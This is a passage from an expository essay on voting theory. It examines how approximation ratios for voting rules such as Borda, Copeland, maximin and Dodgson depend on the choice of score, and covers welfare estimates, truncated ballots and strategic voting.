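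A draw that ignores the ballots already achieves a ratio of 2 for Borda, because the average candidate always has half the highest possible score. The Borda lottery's ratio of 1.98 is barely better than that. The plurality lottery's ratio of 5.5 is higher, but it is a large improvement on the draw's ratio of 100 for plurality. *z-Approximations* (Hassin and Khuller, 2001) describes the same problem in computing. If the worst solution is never more than some factor away from the best, a method that guarantees that factor may return the worst solution.

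The Borda guarantee means little, as a unanimous electorate shows. If every voter submits the same ranking of ten candidates, the lottery has a score ratio of only 1.42, even though it elects everyone's favourite just 20% of the time.

Procaccia accepts that his lotteries for Borda and Copeland barely improve on a random choice, but gives reasons to prefer them. The improvement is larger with few candidates. With four, for example, the Borda ratio is 1.5 instead of 2. The Copeland lottery never elects a Condorcet loser, and both lotteries respond to the ballots. These are good reasons, but the ratio reflects only the first.

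### One rule with several scores

Veto's ratio of 1.01 comes from giving candidates a point for each ballot that doesn't rank them last. Suppose 1,000 voters rank ten candidates, one candidate is last on a single ballot, and the other nine are last on 111 ballots each. The best candidate has 999 points and the average candidate has 900, so picking the winner uniformly at random has a ratio of 1.11. If we count last places instead, the best candidate has 1 and a random winner has 100 on average, so the ratio is 100. If the best candidate had no last places, this ratio would be infinite.

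Service and Adams (2012), in *Strategyproof Approximations of Distance Rationalizable Voting Rules*, proved that when last places are counted, no strategyproof lottery has a worst-case ratio of lower order than n/m. Their proof doesn't rely on dividing by zero, since the best candidate in it has one last place. So strategyproof lotteries approximate veto almost perfectly when the score counts the voters who don't rank a candidate last, but very poorly when it counts the voters who do, even though the two counts add up to n for every candidate.

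The same thing happens with plurality. Suppose 100 voters choose among six candidates, one of whom has 50 first places while the others have ten each. Procaccia's lottery for plurality, which elects a random voter's favourite, then has three different ratios:

| What is counted | Best candidate | Lottery's winner, on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Ballots to change for a unanimous win | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
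| Ballots to change for a majority of first places | 1 | 21 | 21 |

The second and third counts each equal a constant minus the number of first places. Service and Adams proved that the lottery's ratio is at most 2 − 2/n under the second count. Under the third, no strategyproof lottery has a ratio of lower order than n. Service and Adams therefore consider it meaningless to claim, without naming the measure, that plurality can be approximated well.

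For some rules, researchers haven't agreed on a score. The Bucklin rule elects the candidate with the smallest j, where j is the smallest number such that a majority of voters rank the candidate in their top j places. On the 62 ballots, j is 2 for c and d, 3 for a and 4 for b. Procaccia uses m − j as the score, so d scores 2 and a scores 1, a ratio of 2. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) uses j itself, with lower values better, which makes the ratio between a and d 1.5. With Procaccia's score, an equal-chance draw has a worst-case ratio of 4, and he found a strategyproof lottery that lowers it to at most 48/13, or about 3.7.

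Procaccia adds in a footnote that "every voting rule is score-based with respect to some ad hoc score function". Lu and Boutilier give the simplest such function, which gives the winner 1 point and everyone else 0. Every wrong choice then has an infinite ratio. If the winner got 2 points and everyone else 1, the ratio would be 2.

### A zero based on welfare

If a score is meant to estimate welfare, the argument for using it also determines where its zero should be. When utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the earlier conversion from Borda scores to expected welfare adds n and divides by m+1. Adding n is the same as giving every position on a ballot one extra point, so the welfare ratio between d and a is 193/139, or about 1.39.

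The same conversion applies to any Borda ratio under this assumption. An infinite ratio becomes at most m, because a candidate whom everyone ranks last still has some expected welfare. In the 76-voter example for truncated ballots, the score ratio was 1,149/323, or 3.56, and the estimated welfare ratio is 1,225/399, or 3.07. Truncation can still cause a serious loss on those ballots, but the estimated loss is smaller than when it is measured by the score ratio.

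The correction needed depends on the distribution of utilities. With the exponential utilities considered earlier, d's expected welfare on the 62 ballots is 1.37 times a's. Rescaling the points so that last place gets 0, as is common in papers on voting rules, would raise this ratio to 1.50.

Harmonic scores are justified differently, as upper limits on welfare, so they have a different zero. If we subtracted 1/4 from the points for each place on the 62 ballots, last place would get 0 and the harmonic ratio between d and a would rise from 1.19 to 1.36, but the scores would no longer be valid upper limits. Much of the difference between 1.19 and the Borda ratio of 1.70 therefore comes from the points that harmonic scoring gives for last place.

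The harmonic rule's positive score for last place is not the main reason it does better than Borda with truncated ballots. With 20 candidates and five names per ballot, lowering the harmonic points so that last place and unlisted candidates both get 0 raises the worst-case ratio only from about 1.93 to 2.02, compared with 3.56 for Borda.

The correction for Borda assumes that no candidate is worth less than 0 to anyone. If utilities were uniform between 1 and 2, d's expected welfare would be only 1.12 times a's. If they were uniform between −1 and 1, because a bad winner could leave voters worse off than an empty post, d's expected welfare would be 15.2 and a's would be −6.4. The ratio would be negative and have no sensible interpretation. We can't tell from the ballots which range is right.

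No welfare argument determines where the Copeland score should be set to zero. In the proof of Ayadi and colleagues, truncation elects a candidate who loses to every other candidate, even though another candidate beats everyone. Their scores are 0 and m−1, so the ratio is infinite. If every candidate started with one point, the scores would be 1 and m, and the ratio for the same outcome would be m. Ayadi and colleagues acknowledge that the Copeland score can be defined in several ways, and that their result requires a Condorcet loser to have a score of 0. Some researchers subtract defeats from victories, which would give the two candidates −(m−1) and m−1 and make the ratio −1.

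### Measures that don't depend on the zero

The simplest alternative is to subtract the scores instead of dividing them. Candidate d has 54 more Borda points than a whether last place gets 0, 1 or 10, because the constant cancels out. The difference is also easy to interpret, since it means that voters rank d an average of 0.87 places higher than a. In the veto example with 1,000 voters, the winner of the draw has an average of 99 more last places than the best candidate, and so 99 fewer points.

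Lu and Boutilier call this difference regret and use it to choose winners from incomplete ballots. The method, known as minimax regret, finds each candidate's largest possible regret across all ways of completing the ballots and elects the candidate for whom it is smallest.

Minimising the worst ratio can lead to a different choice from minimising the worst regret. Suppose that electing p risks a score of 20 when the best candidate has 30, while electing q risks a score of 38 when the best candidate has 50. Then q has the lower ratio (1.32 against 1.5), but p has the lower regret (10 against 12). If every candidate had 100 extra points, the regrets would stay the same, but p would also have the lower ratio (1.083 against 1.087).

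Like the ratio method, minimax regret can elect a candidate who is certain to lose. In an example by Lu and Boutilier with two points per ballot, b is sure to get 2k points, but either a or c must get at least 2k+1. Electing b risks a regret of k+1, while electing a or c risks 2k+1, so minimax regret elects b. That choice is reasonable for avoiding a large loss, but not for finding the true winner.

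Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, measure how many ballots would have to change for the chosen candidate to become the true winner. This works even for rules with no natural score, such as run-offs or the US electoral college. If voters won't lie for a gain of 0.001 or less on a utility scale from 0 to 1, a lottery can stay very close to any rule. With 100 million voters and three candidates, the lottery's winner is always within about 12,500 ballots of being the true winner.

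A difference still depends on the unit. A loss of 54 points is serious with 62 voters but trivial with a million. Dividing by the best score would make the measure depend on the zero again, and no other formula using only the best score and the chosen one can avoid both problems. Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, report a proof of this for optimisation problems in general. Changing the unit and the zero can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order, so 131 and 77 could become 2 and 1, or 100 and 99. A measure unaffected by such changes would therefore have to rate every wrong choice as equally bad.

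The main example is a network of points joined by links. Finding the fewest points that touch every link is the same task as finding the most points with no links between them, because the points left out of one set make up the other. If the smallest covering set has 50 of 100 points, a method that takes all 100 has a ratio of 2 on the first task. It leaves no points for the second task, where the best answer has 50, so its ratio there is infinite.

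The solution is to add a third value as a reference point. Ausiello and Paschos use the worst possible result. On the 62 ballots, b has the lowest Borda score, 45, and a's score is 37% of the way from b's to d's. Weber, Samuel Merrill, and later Armstrong and Mattei in their simulations measure from the average score of a random winner instead. This also works for a single profile. On the 62 ballots that average is 93, so a's share of the possible gain over a random winner is (77 − 93)/(131 − 93), or −42%.

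| Points from first place to last | Score of d | Score of a | Ratio | Difference | Share of the gain from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 131 | 77 | 1.70 | 54 | −42% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 193 | 139 | 1.39 | 54 | −42% |
| 13, 12, 11, 10 | 751 | 697 | 1.08 | 54 | −42% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 38.6 | 27.8 | 1.39 | 10.8 | −42% |

The last row gives expected welfare under uniform utilities. The share of the gain is the same in all four rows. It is negative, which means that a is a worse choice than drawing lots, and none of the ratios shows this. The share is also negative under the other scores that elect d, at −7% under harmonic, −21% under maximin and −33% under Copeland.

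This measure also corrects the comparison between Procaccia's lotteries. On the ballots with the worst ratios for 100 candidates, the plurality lottery achieves 9% of the possible gain over an equal-chance draw, and the Borda lottery 1%.

The share of the gain doesn't depend on where the zero is set, but it still depends on how the scores are spaced. Harmonic and Borda points give different shares, and squaring the Copeland scores would change a's share. The measure can also make small losses look large. When the candidates have almost equal scores, choosing one with the average score captures 0% of the gain, even if the loss per voter is tiny.

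The reference point also depends on who is running. Suppose a fifth candidate joins the 62-ballot election and every voter ranks the newcomer last. Each of the other candidates gains 62 Borda points, so the difference between d and a stays at 54 points, but their ratio falls from 1.70 to 1.39, as it did when every place was worth one more point. The average score becomes 124, and a's share of the gain rises from −42% to 22%.

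## Whether a poor ratio matters less when the score is not a welfare measure

When voters name five of 20 candidates, the worst-case score ratio is at least 15 for maximin and has no limit for Copeland. Ayadi and colleagues accept that these figures are bad, but suggest that they matter less than similar figures for Borda would, because maximin and Copeland scores make less sense as measures of social welfare. They are partly right. If a score doesn't measure welfare, its ratio is weak evidence of whether voters have lost anything. But this applies to good ratios as well as poor ones, and voters may object to a winner for reasons other than welfare.

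### The argument for a discount

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Ayadi and colleagues hold that Borda scores mean something beyond picking the winner. They think this is true of other positional scores to a slightly lesser extent, and of maximin and Copeland scores less still. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score ratio shows how bad a wrong winner is only to the extent that the scores show how good the candidates are.
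2. Borda scores show this best, other positional scores slightly less well, and maximin and Copeland scores least well.
3. With truncated ballots, maximin and Copeland have very poor worst-case ratios.
4. Therefore, these ratios are a weaker objection to truncating ballots under maximin or Copeland than equally poor ratios would be under Borda.

The 62-ballot example supports the first premise, because at most one of its four score ratios could measure how many times better d was than a.

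The ranking of the scores is harder to defend. The chapter by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which the 2020 version cites for Borda, rejects Borda as a way to judge welfare. A better reason, from Lu and colleagues, is that Borda scores are provably good proxies for total utility when utilities come from certain distributions. But other distributions favour other scores. With four candidates and exponential utilities, for example, the best points are closer to harmonic points than to Borda points.

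The conclusion concerns only how much a given ratio should worry us. It doesn't imply that truncated ballots produce better winners under Copeland than under Borda.

### A Condorcet loser elected by 22 voters

Ayadi and colleagues prove that Copeland's ratio has no limit by constructing a set of ballots for any number of candidates. With five candidates and two names per ballot, it needs 22 voters: one for each of the 20 possible ways to name a first and a second choice, and two more who name x first and y second. In the full rankings, voters who didn't name x rank x last, and voters who didn't name y rank y third.

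On the truncated ballots, x beats each rival by 9 to 7 and wins. But for each rival, six voters named neither that rival nor x, and all six prefer the rival. On the full ballots, x therefore loses every contest by 13 to 9, while y beats x and wins its other contests by 15 to 7. Truncation has elected x, the Condorcet loser, instead of y, the Condorcet winner. On the full ballots, x has a Copeland score of 0 and y has a score of 4.

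Candidate x is first on six ballots, second on four and last on 12, which gives a Borda score of 36. Candidate y is first on four, second on six and third on 12, and scores 58. The Borda ratio is 58/36, or 1.61. Under uniform utilities, the estimate of welfare adds one point per ballot to the Borda score, which gives 58 for x and 80 for y. The welfare ratio is therefore 80/58, or about 1.4.

Choosing x over y does lose welfare. If utilities are independent and uniform, y's actual welfare exceeds x's by 3.7 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so y is almost certainly the better candidate. But the loss is far smaller than an infinite ratio would imply, so giving the ratio less weight is justified here.

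The other rules make it even clearer that Copeland's infinite ratio exaggerates the loss. Here Borda, harmonic and maximin also elect x from the truncated ballots and y from the full ones, so the voters get the same wrong winner under all four rules and only the ratio differs.

### Twenty candidates in a circle

The bad case for maximin is the circle of 20 voters and 20 candidates described earlier, in which every candidate appears once in each of the top five places and a tie-break elects x. The 15 voters who don't have x in their top five now rank x last, and the 15 who don't have x's neighbour y in their top five again rank y sixth. The maximin scores are still 1 for x and 15 for y.

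Candidates x and y each get 85 Borda points from their top-five places. Candidate x gets no other points, but y gets 14 from each of the other 15 ballots, for a total of 295. The Borda ratio is 295/85, or about 3.47, and the estimated welfare ratio is 315/105, or 3.

The discount is justified here too, since the maximin ratio of 15 overstates the loss by a factor of five. But the loss is still large, because with uniform utilities x has an expected welfare of 5 and y has 15, out of a possible 20. An organiser who dismissed the ratio because maximin scores don't measure welfare would overlook that loss.

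For both sets of ballots in the table, all four rules elect y when the ballots are full and x when they are truncated, though in the circle they need a tie-break to elect x.

| Ratio of y to x | 22 voters, 5 candidates | 20 voters, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | infinite | infinite |
| Maximin score | 1.44 | 15 |
| Borda score | 1.61 | 3.47 |
| Harmonic score | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| Estimated welfare, uniform utilities | 1.38 | 3.00 |
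| Estimated welfare, exponential utilities | 1.24 | 2.54 |

The loss is larger in the circle because there are more candidates, not because maximin is riskier to truncate than Copeland. With 20 candidates and still only two names requested, the 22-voter construction grows to 382 voters, of whom 342 rank x last and y third. The Borda scores are 741 for x and 6,553 for y, and y's estimated welfare is 6.2 times x's. The Copeland ratio is infinite, as it was when the estimated welfare ratio was 1.4. We can therefore learn very little about the size of the loss from an infinite Copeland ratio, but that doesn't mean the loss is small.

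### When a score ratio limits the loss of welfare

A score's ratios can be useful even if the score doesn't equal welfare. Suppose every candidate's welfare is at least c times their score and at most C times their score, where c is above zero. Let y be the candidate with the most welfare and x the winner. Then y's welfare is at most C times y's score, and x's welfare is at least c times x's score. Dividing shows that the welfare ratio is at most C/c times the score ratio.

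By the same reasoning, the welfare of the candidate with the best score is at least the winner's welfare multiplied by c/C and by the score ratio. A poor score ratio therefore proves that voters have lost welfare only if it is greater than C/c.

For example, suppose a voter's utility for a candidate is always within 20% of an amount proportional to the candidate's Borda points plus one. Then C/c is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. On the 22 ballots, y's welfare is between 0.92 and 2.07 times x's, so x could be slightly better. In the circle, y's welfare is between 2 and 4.5 times x's, so we can tell from the ballots that the loss is substantial.

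If voters can have any utilities that fit their rankings, c is 0 for Borda, because everyone may rank a candidate second and still get nothing if that candidate wins. Even a perfect Borda ratio of 1 then guarantees nothing about actual welfare. Other rules share this weakness. Flanigan and colleagues point out that every rule that picks a winner without a lottery can elect a candidate who is worth almost nothing to the voters.

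Unit-sum utilities help only partly. For the harmonic score, C is 1 because a candidate's welfare is never more than that score, but c is still 0. For plurality, c is 1/m because a first choice is worth at least 1/m. There is no C for plurality, because a candidate with no first places can still have positive welfare.

Under unit-sum utilities, the 22 ballots also don't determine whether x or y gives voters more total utility. Suppose x's six first-choice supporters are indifferent between all five candidates, and everyone else favours y as much as their ranking allows. Then y's total utility is 7.25 times x's. If instead y's four first-choice supporters are indifferent and everyone else favours x as much as their ranking allows, x's total is 10.4 times y's. The Condorcet loser could therefore be much better for the voters than the Condorcet winner, and no score ratio can rule this out.

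The estimates of 1.4 and 3 avoid this problem because they concern expected welfare under the assumption of uniform utilities. Expected welfare is then proportional to the Borda score plus one point per ballot, so c and C are equal and the conversion loses nothing.

### Lack of evidence is not safety

A weaker link between score and welfare means a higher C/c, which loosens both limits on the welfare loss. If C/c is 20, a score ratio of 15 doesn't prove that voters have lost any welfare, but a score ratio of 1 is compatible with a twentyfold loss. The discount therefore doesn't show that truncating ballots is safer under Copeland or maximin than under Borda.

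An organiser who is worried about welfare should therefore assess it directly, rather than dismiss a poor ratio because the score is a weak measure of welfare. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* does this for truncated ballots, so its results don't involve any rule's score.

The discount also assumes that welfare is the only thing that matters. People often choose Copeland because they want the winner to have majority support, and for them the Copeland score measures the right thing. On the 22 ballots, a group that adopted Copeland to respect majorities ends up with x, even though a majority prefers every other candidate to x. The fact that Copeland scores don't measure welfare does not excuse this result.

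However, the Copeland ratio is also a crude measure of this failure. If three of the 12 voters who rank x last had ranked x first, x would have beaten every rival by 12 to 10. In the circle, only one of the 20 voters prefers x to y, so x would need ten more to beat y. The Copeland ratio is infinite in both cases, while the maximin ratio reflects the difference, at 1.44 in the first case and 15 in the second.

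Maximin scores also have some bearing on welfare if voters and candidates are points in a space. The winner's score then guarantees that their total distance from the voters is at most 3.9 times the minimum on the 22 ballots, and at most 39 times the minimum in the circle. So a poor maximin ratio matters more than a poor Copeland ratio. A very high maximin ratio means that the winner has little support in at least one contest and that this guarantee is weak, though the ratio isn't the factor by which welfare falls.

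### When votes are evidence of a fact

People sometimes vote on a question that has a correct answer, such as which of several diagnoses is right. Ayadi and colleagues point out that when votes are evidence about such a question, the chance of finding the true winner matters more than the score ratio. A wrong diagnosis doesn't become more useful because it received almost as many points as the right one. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that, for dishonest voting, the probability of successful manipulation is the only sensible measure if all we care about is whether the true winner is chosen.

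How often manipulation succeeds and how much score it loses can give very different impressions. In one simulation, 100 honest voters with moderate agreement ranked six candidates under Borda, and ten manipulators tried to elect the candidate who was second in the reference ranking. The manipulators succeeded 68% of the time, but the average loss was only 4% of the best Borda score. This result would be a serious failure if the question had one correct answer, but possibly a minor one if the voters were choosing a restaurant.

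In tests of truncated ballots, however, the "true winner" is the winner on the full ballots, and voters may be wrong even when they rank everyone. A high rate of agreement with full ballots is therefore useful only if full ballots are reliable. Suppose a rule finds the correct answer 90% of the time from full ballots, and truncated ballots give the same winner as full ballots 80% of the time. The truncated winner could then be correct anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time.

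### The price of anarchy in voting

Researchers have also used score ratios to measure the damage from strategic voting. *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) starts with honest votes and lets voters take turns changing their own vote whenever this produces a winner they prefer. If the process reaches a point where nobody can gain from another change, the original winner's score is divided by the final winner's, with both scores calculated from the honest votes. The worst-case ratio is a version of what economists call the price of anarchy, the loss from letting everyone act in their own interest.

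For plurality, the final winner has at most one honest vote fewer than the original winner. Voters switch only from a candidate who isn't winning to one who then wins, so a candidate who starts two votes behind can never catch up. With ten candidates and 1,000 voters, the ratio is at most 1.02. The worst ratio is at least of order m, the number of candidates, for veto with at least four candidates, and at least of order n, the number of voters, for Borda. Brânzei and colleagues describe these results as "very good" for plurality, "not bad" for veto and "very bad" for Borda.

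They also accept that using the score as the measure of quality is perhaps "the most debatable aspect" of their model, and mention total utility as an alternative. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, tested how much this choice matters. They kept plurality as the voting rule but gave voters fixed utilities for each place in their rankings, so that a second choice could be worth something. A case with 20 voters, built in the same way as theirs, shows the effect:

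- Seven voters rank p, r, q.
- Seven voters rank q, p, r.
- Four voters rank r, q, p.
- Two voters rank r, p, q.

Candidates p and q have seven first places each, and a tie-break elects p. The supporters of r then switch one at a time to whichever of p and q they prefer, and each switch changes the winner. More of them prefer q, so q wins in the end. The plurality ratio is 1, because p and q have the same number of honest votes. But if utilities equal Borda points, electing p gives a total welfare of 23, while electing q gives 18. In the same construction with 2,000 voters, p and q have 667 supporters each, and 334 of r's supporters prefer q while 332 prefer p. The welfare gap is then 665 points, and the plurality ratio is still 1.

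Kavner and Xia proved that the worst loss grows in proportion to the number of voters whenever a second choice is worth more than a last choice. The "very good" result for plurality therefore depends on the assumption that only first choices count. If we discount bad ratios because a score measures welfare poorly, we should discount good ones for the same reason.

A similar problem affects scheduling polls, in which people mark every time that suits them. In *How Bad is Selfish Doodle Voting?*, Anthony and Chung (2018) found that the price of anarchy is unbounded even when the group chooses a time with many yes votes.

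Borda's poor result should also be discounted somewhat, even though Borda scores have the strongest claim to measure welfare. No Borda score can exceed n(m−1), so the ratio can grow in proportion to n only if the final winner's score barely grows with the electorate, which means that nearly everyone ranks the winner last. But under uniform utilities, the estimated welfare ratio can't exceed m. With ten candidates, the estimated loss is at most tenfold, which is still terrible, but that limit is the same for a hundred voters or a million.

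By comparison, the verdict on veto seems too favorable. In the example Brânzei and colleagues use for their proof, ten candidates would require 377 voters, 337 of whom rank the final winner last. This candidate seems to have no chance at first, so voters veto stronger rivals until the candidate they have stopped vetoing wins. The score ratio is 375/40, or about 9.4. The rule has elected a candidate whom 89% of the voters like least, even though a ratio of order m sounds much better than one of order n.

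Worst cases also don't show whether strategic voting can help. Kavner and Xia found that it raises average welfare when every ranking is equally likely, because supporters of weaker candidates settle close races in favour of the candidate the majority prefers. In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) showed that this depends on the distribution of rankings. In their model, two groups of equal size tend to rank the candidates p, q, r and q, r, p respectively, while the remaining voters favour r and divide evenly between p and q. With an even number of voters, strategic voting lowers average welfare if each of the two groups has more than 40% of the electorate, and raises it if each has less. Tie-breaking can matter too. In *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability*, Bailey and Tovey (2024) found that random tie-breaking reduces the harm from manipulation under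 plurality, while a fixed order reduces it under majority judgment, a rule based on grades.

Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, measures the price of anarchy by the chance that the group finds the correct answer, instead of treating scores as welfare. He argues that welfare is "often not well-defined" in voting. In one of his examples, four voters choose among four possible answers. Those with evidence for the first or second answer vote for the first, and those with evidence for the third or fourth vote for the fourth. No voter can do better by changing their vote alone, but the group is always wrong when the second or third answer is correct. The ratio here compares probabilities of success, so it has a natural zero and a clear meaning.

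### Approximating Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson, who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a voting rule in 1876 that elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between adjacent candidates on the ballots that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner, so lower scores are better. On the 62 ballots, d scores 0, c scores 7, a scores 24 and b scores 51.

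Dodgson scores are very hard to compute in large elections, so researchers look for rules that approximate them. In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson’s Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) treat each approximation as a voting rule in its own right and judge it by its other properties as well as its ratio. They acknowledge that using ratios this way assumes a candidate's score is proportional, or inversely proportional, to how desirable the candidate is for society. They add that adding a constant to every score would leave the winner unchanged but fundamentally alter the approximation problem.

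Only a Condorcet winner has a Dodgson score of 0, so any approximation with a finite ratio must elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. An infinite ratio means that a rule has failed to do so, which matters to anyone who shares Dodgson's aim, whether or not the score measures welfare. But it doesn't show how far the elected candidate is from being a Condorcet winner. On the 22 ballots, y has a Dodgson score of 0 and x has 12, so electing x gives an infinite ratio, even though changing three ballots would be enough to make x the Condorcet winner.

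Caragiannis and colleagues also show that giving a rule a property voters want can require a poor ratio. Dodgson's own rule lacks two basic properties of this kind: a winner can lose after some voters move that candidate up their ballots, and copying every ballot the same number of times can change who wins. Correcting the first defect doesn't require a poor ratio, since they found a rule with a ratio of at most 2 under which a winner never loses by gaining support.

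Correcting the second defect worsens the ratio much more. Suppose one candidate ties with many rivals, and another loses to only a few. The tied candidate needs one more vote against each rival however many times we copy the ballots, while the losing candidate needs more votes with each copy. After enough copies, the tied candidate is closer to being a Condorcet winner, so a rule that ignores copying must also elect that candidate in the original electorate, where the other may be much closer. The ratio of any such rule is therefore at least of order m log m.

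Nicolaus Tideman's simplified version of Dodgson's rule achieves this order. It is easy to compute, elects Condorcet winners, never makes a winner lose by gaining support, and gives the same result when every ballot is copied the same number of times. Caragiannis and colleagues see its ratio as an argument in its favour when there are few candidates, because no rule with this last property can improve on the ratio by more than a constant factor. When there are many candidates, they see this limit as a criticism of Dodgson's rule.
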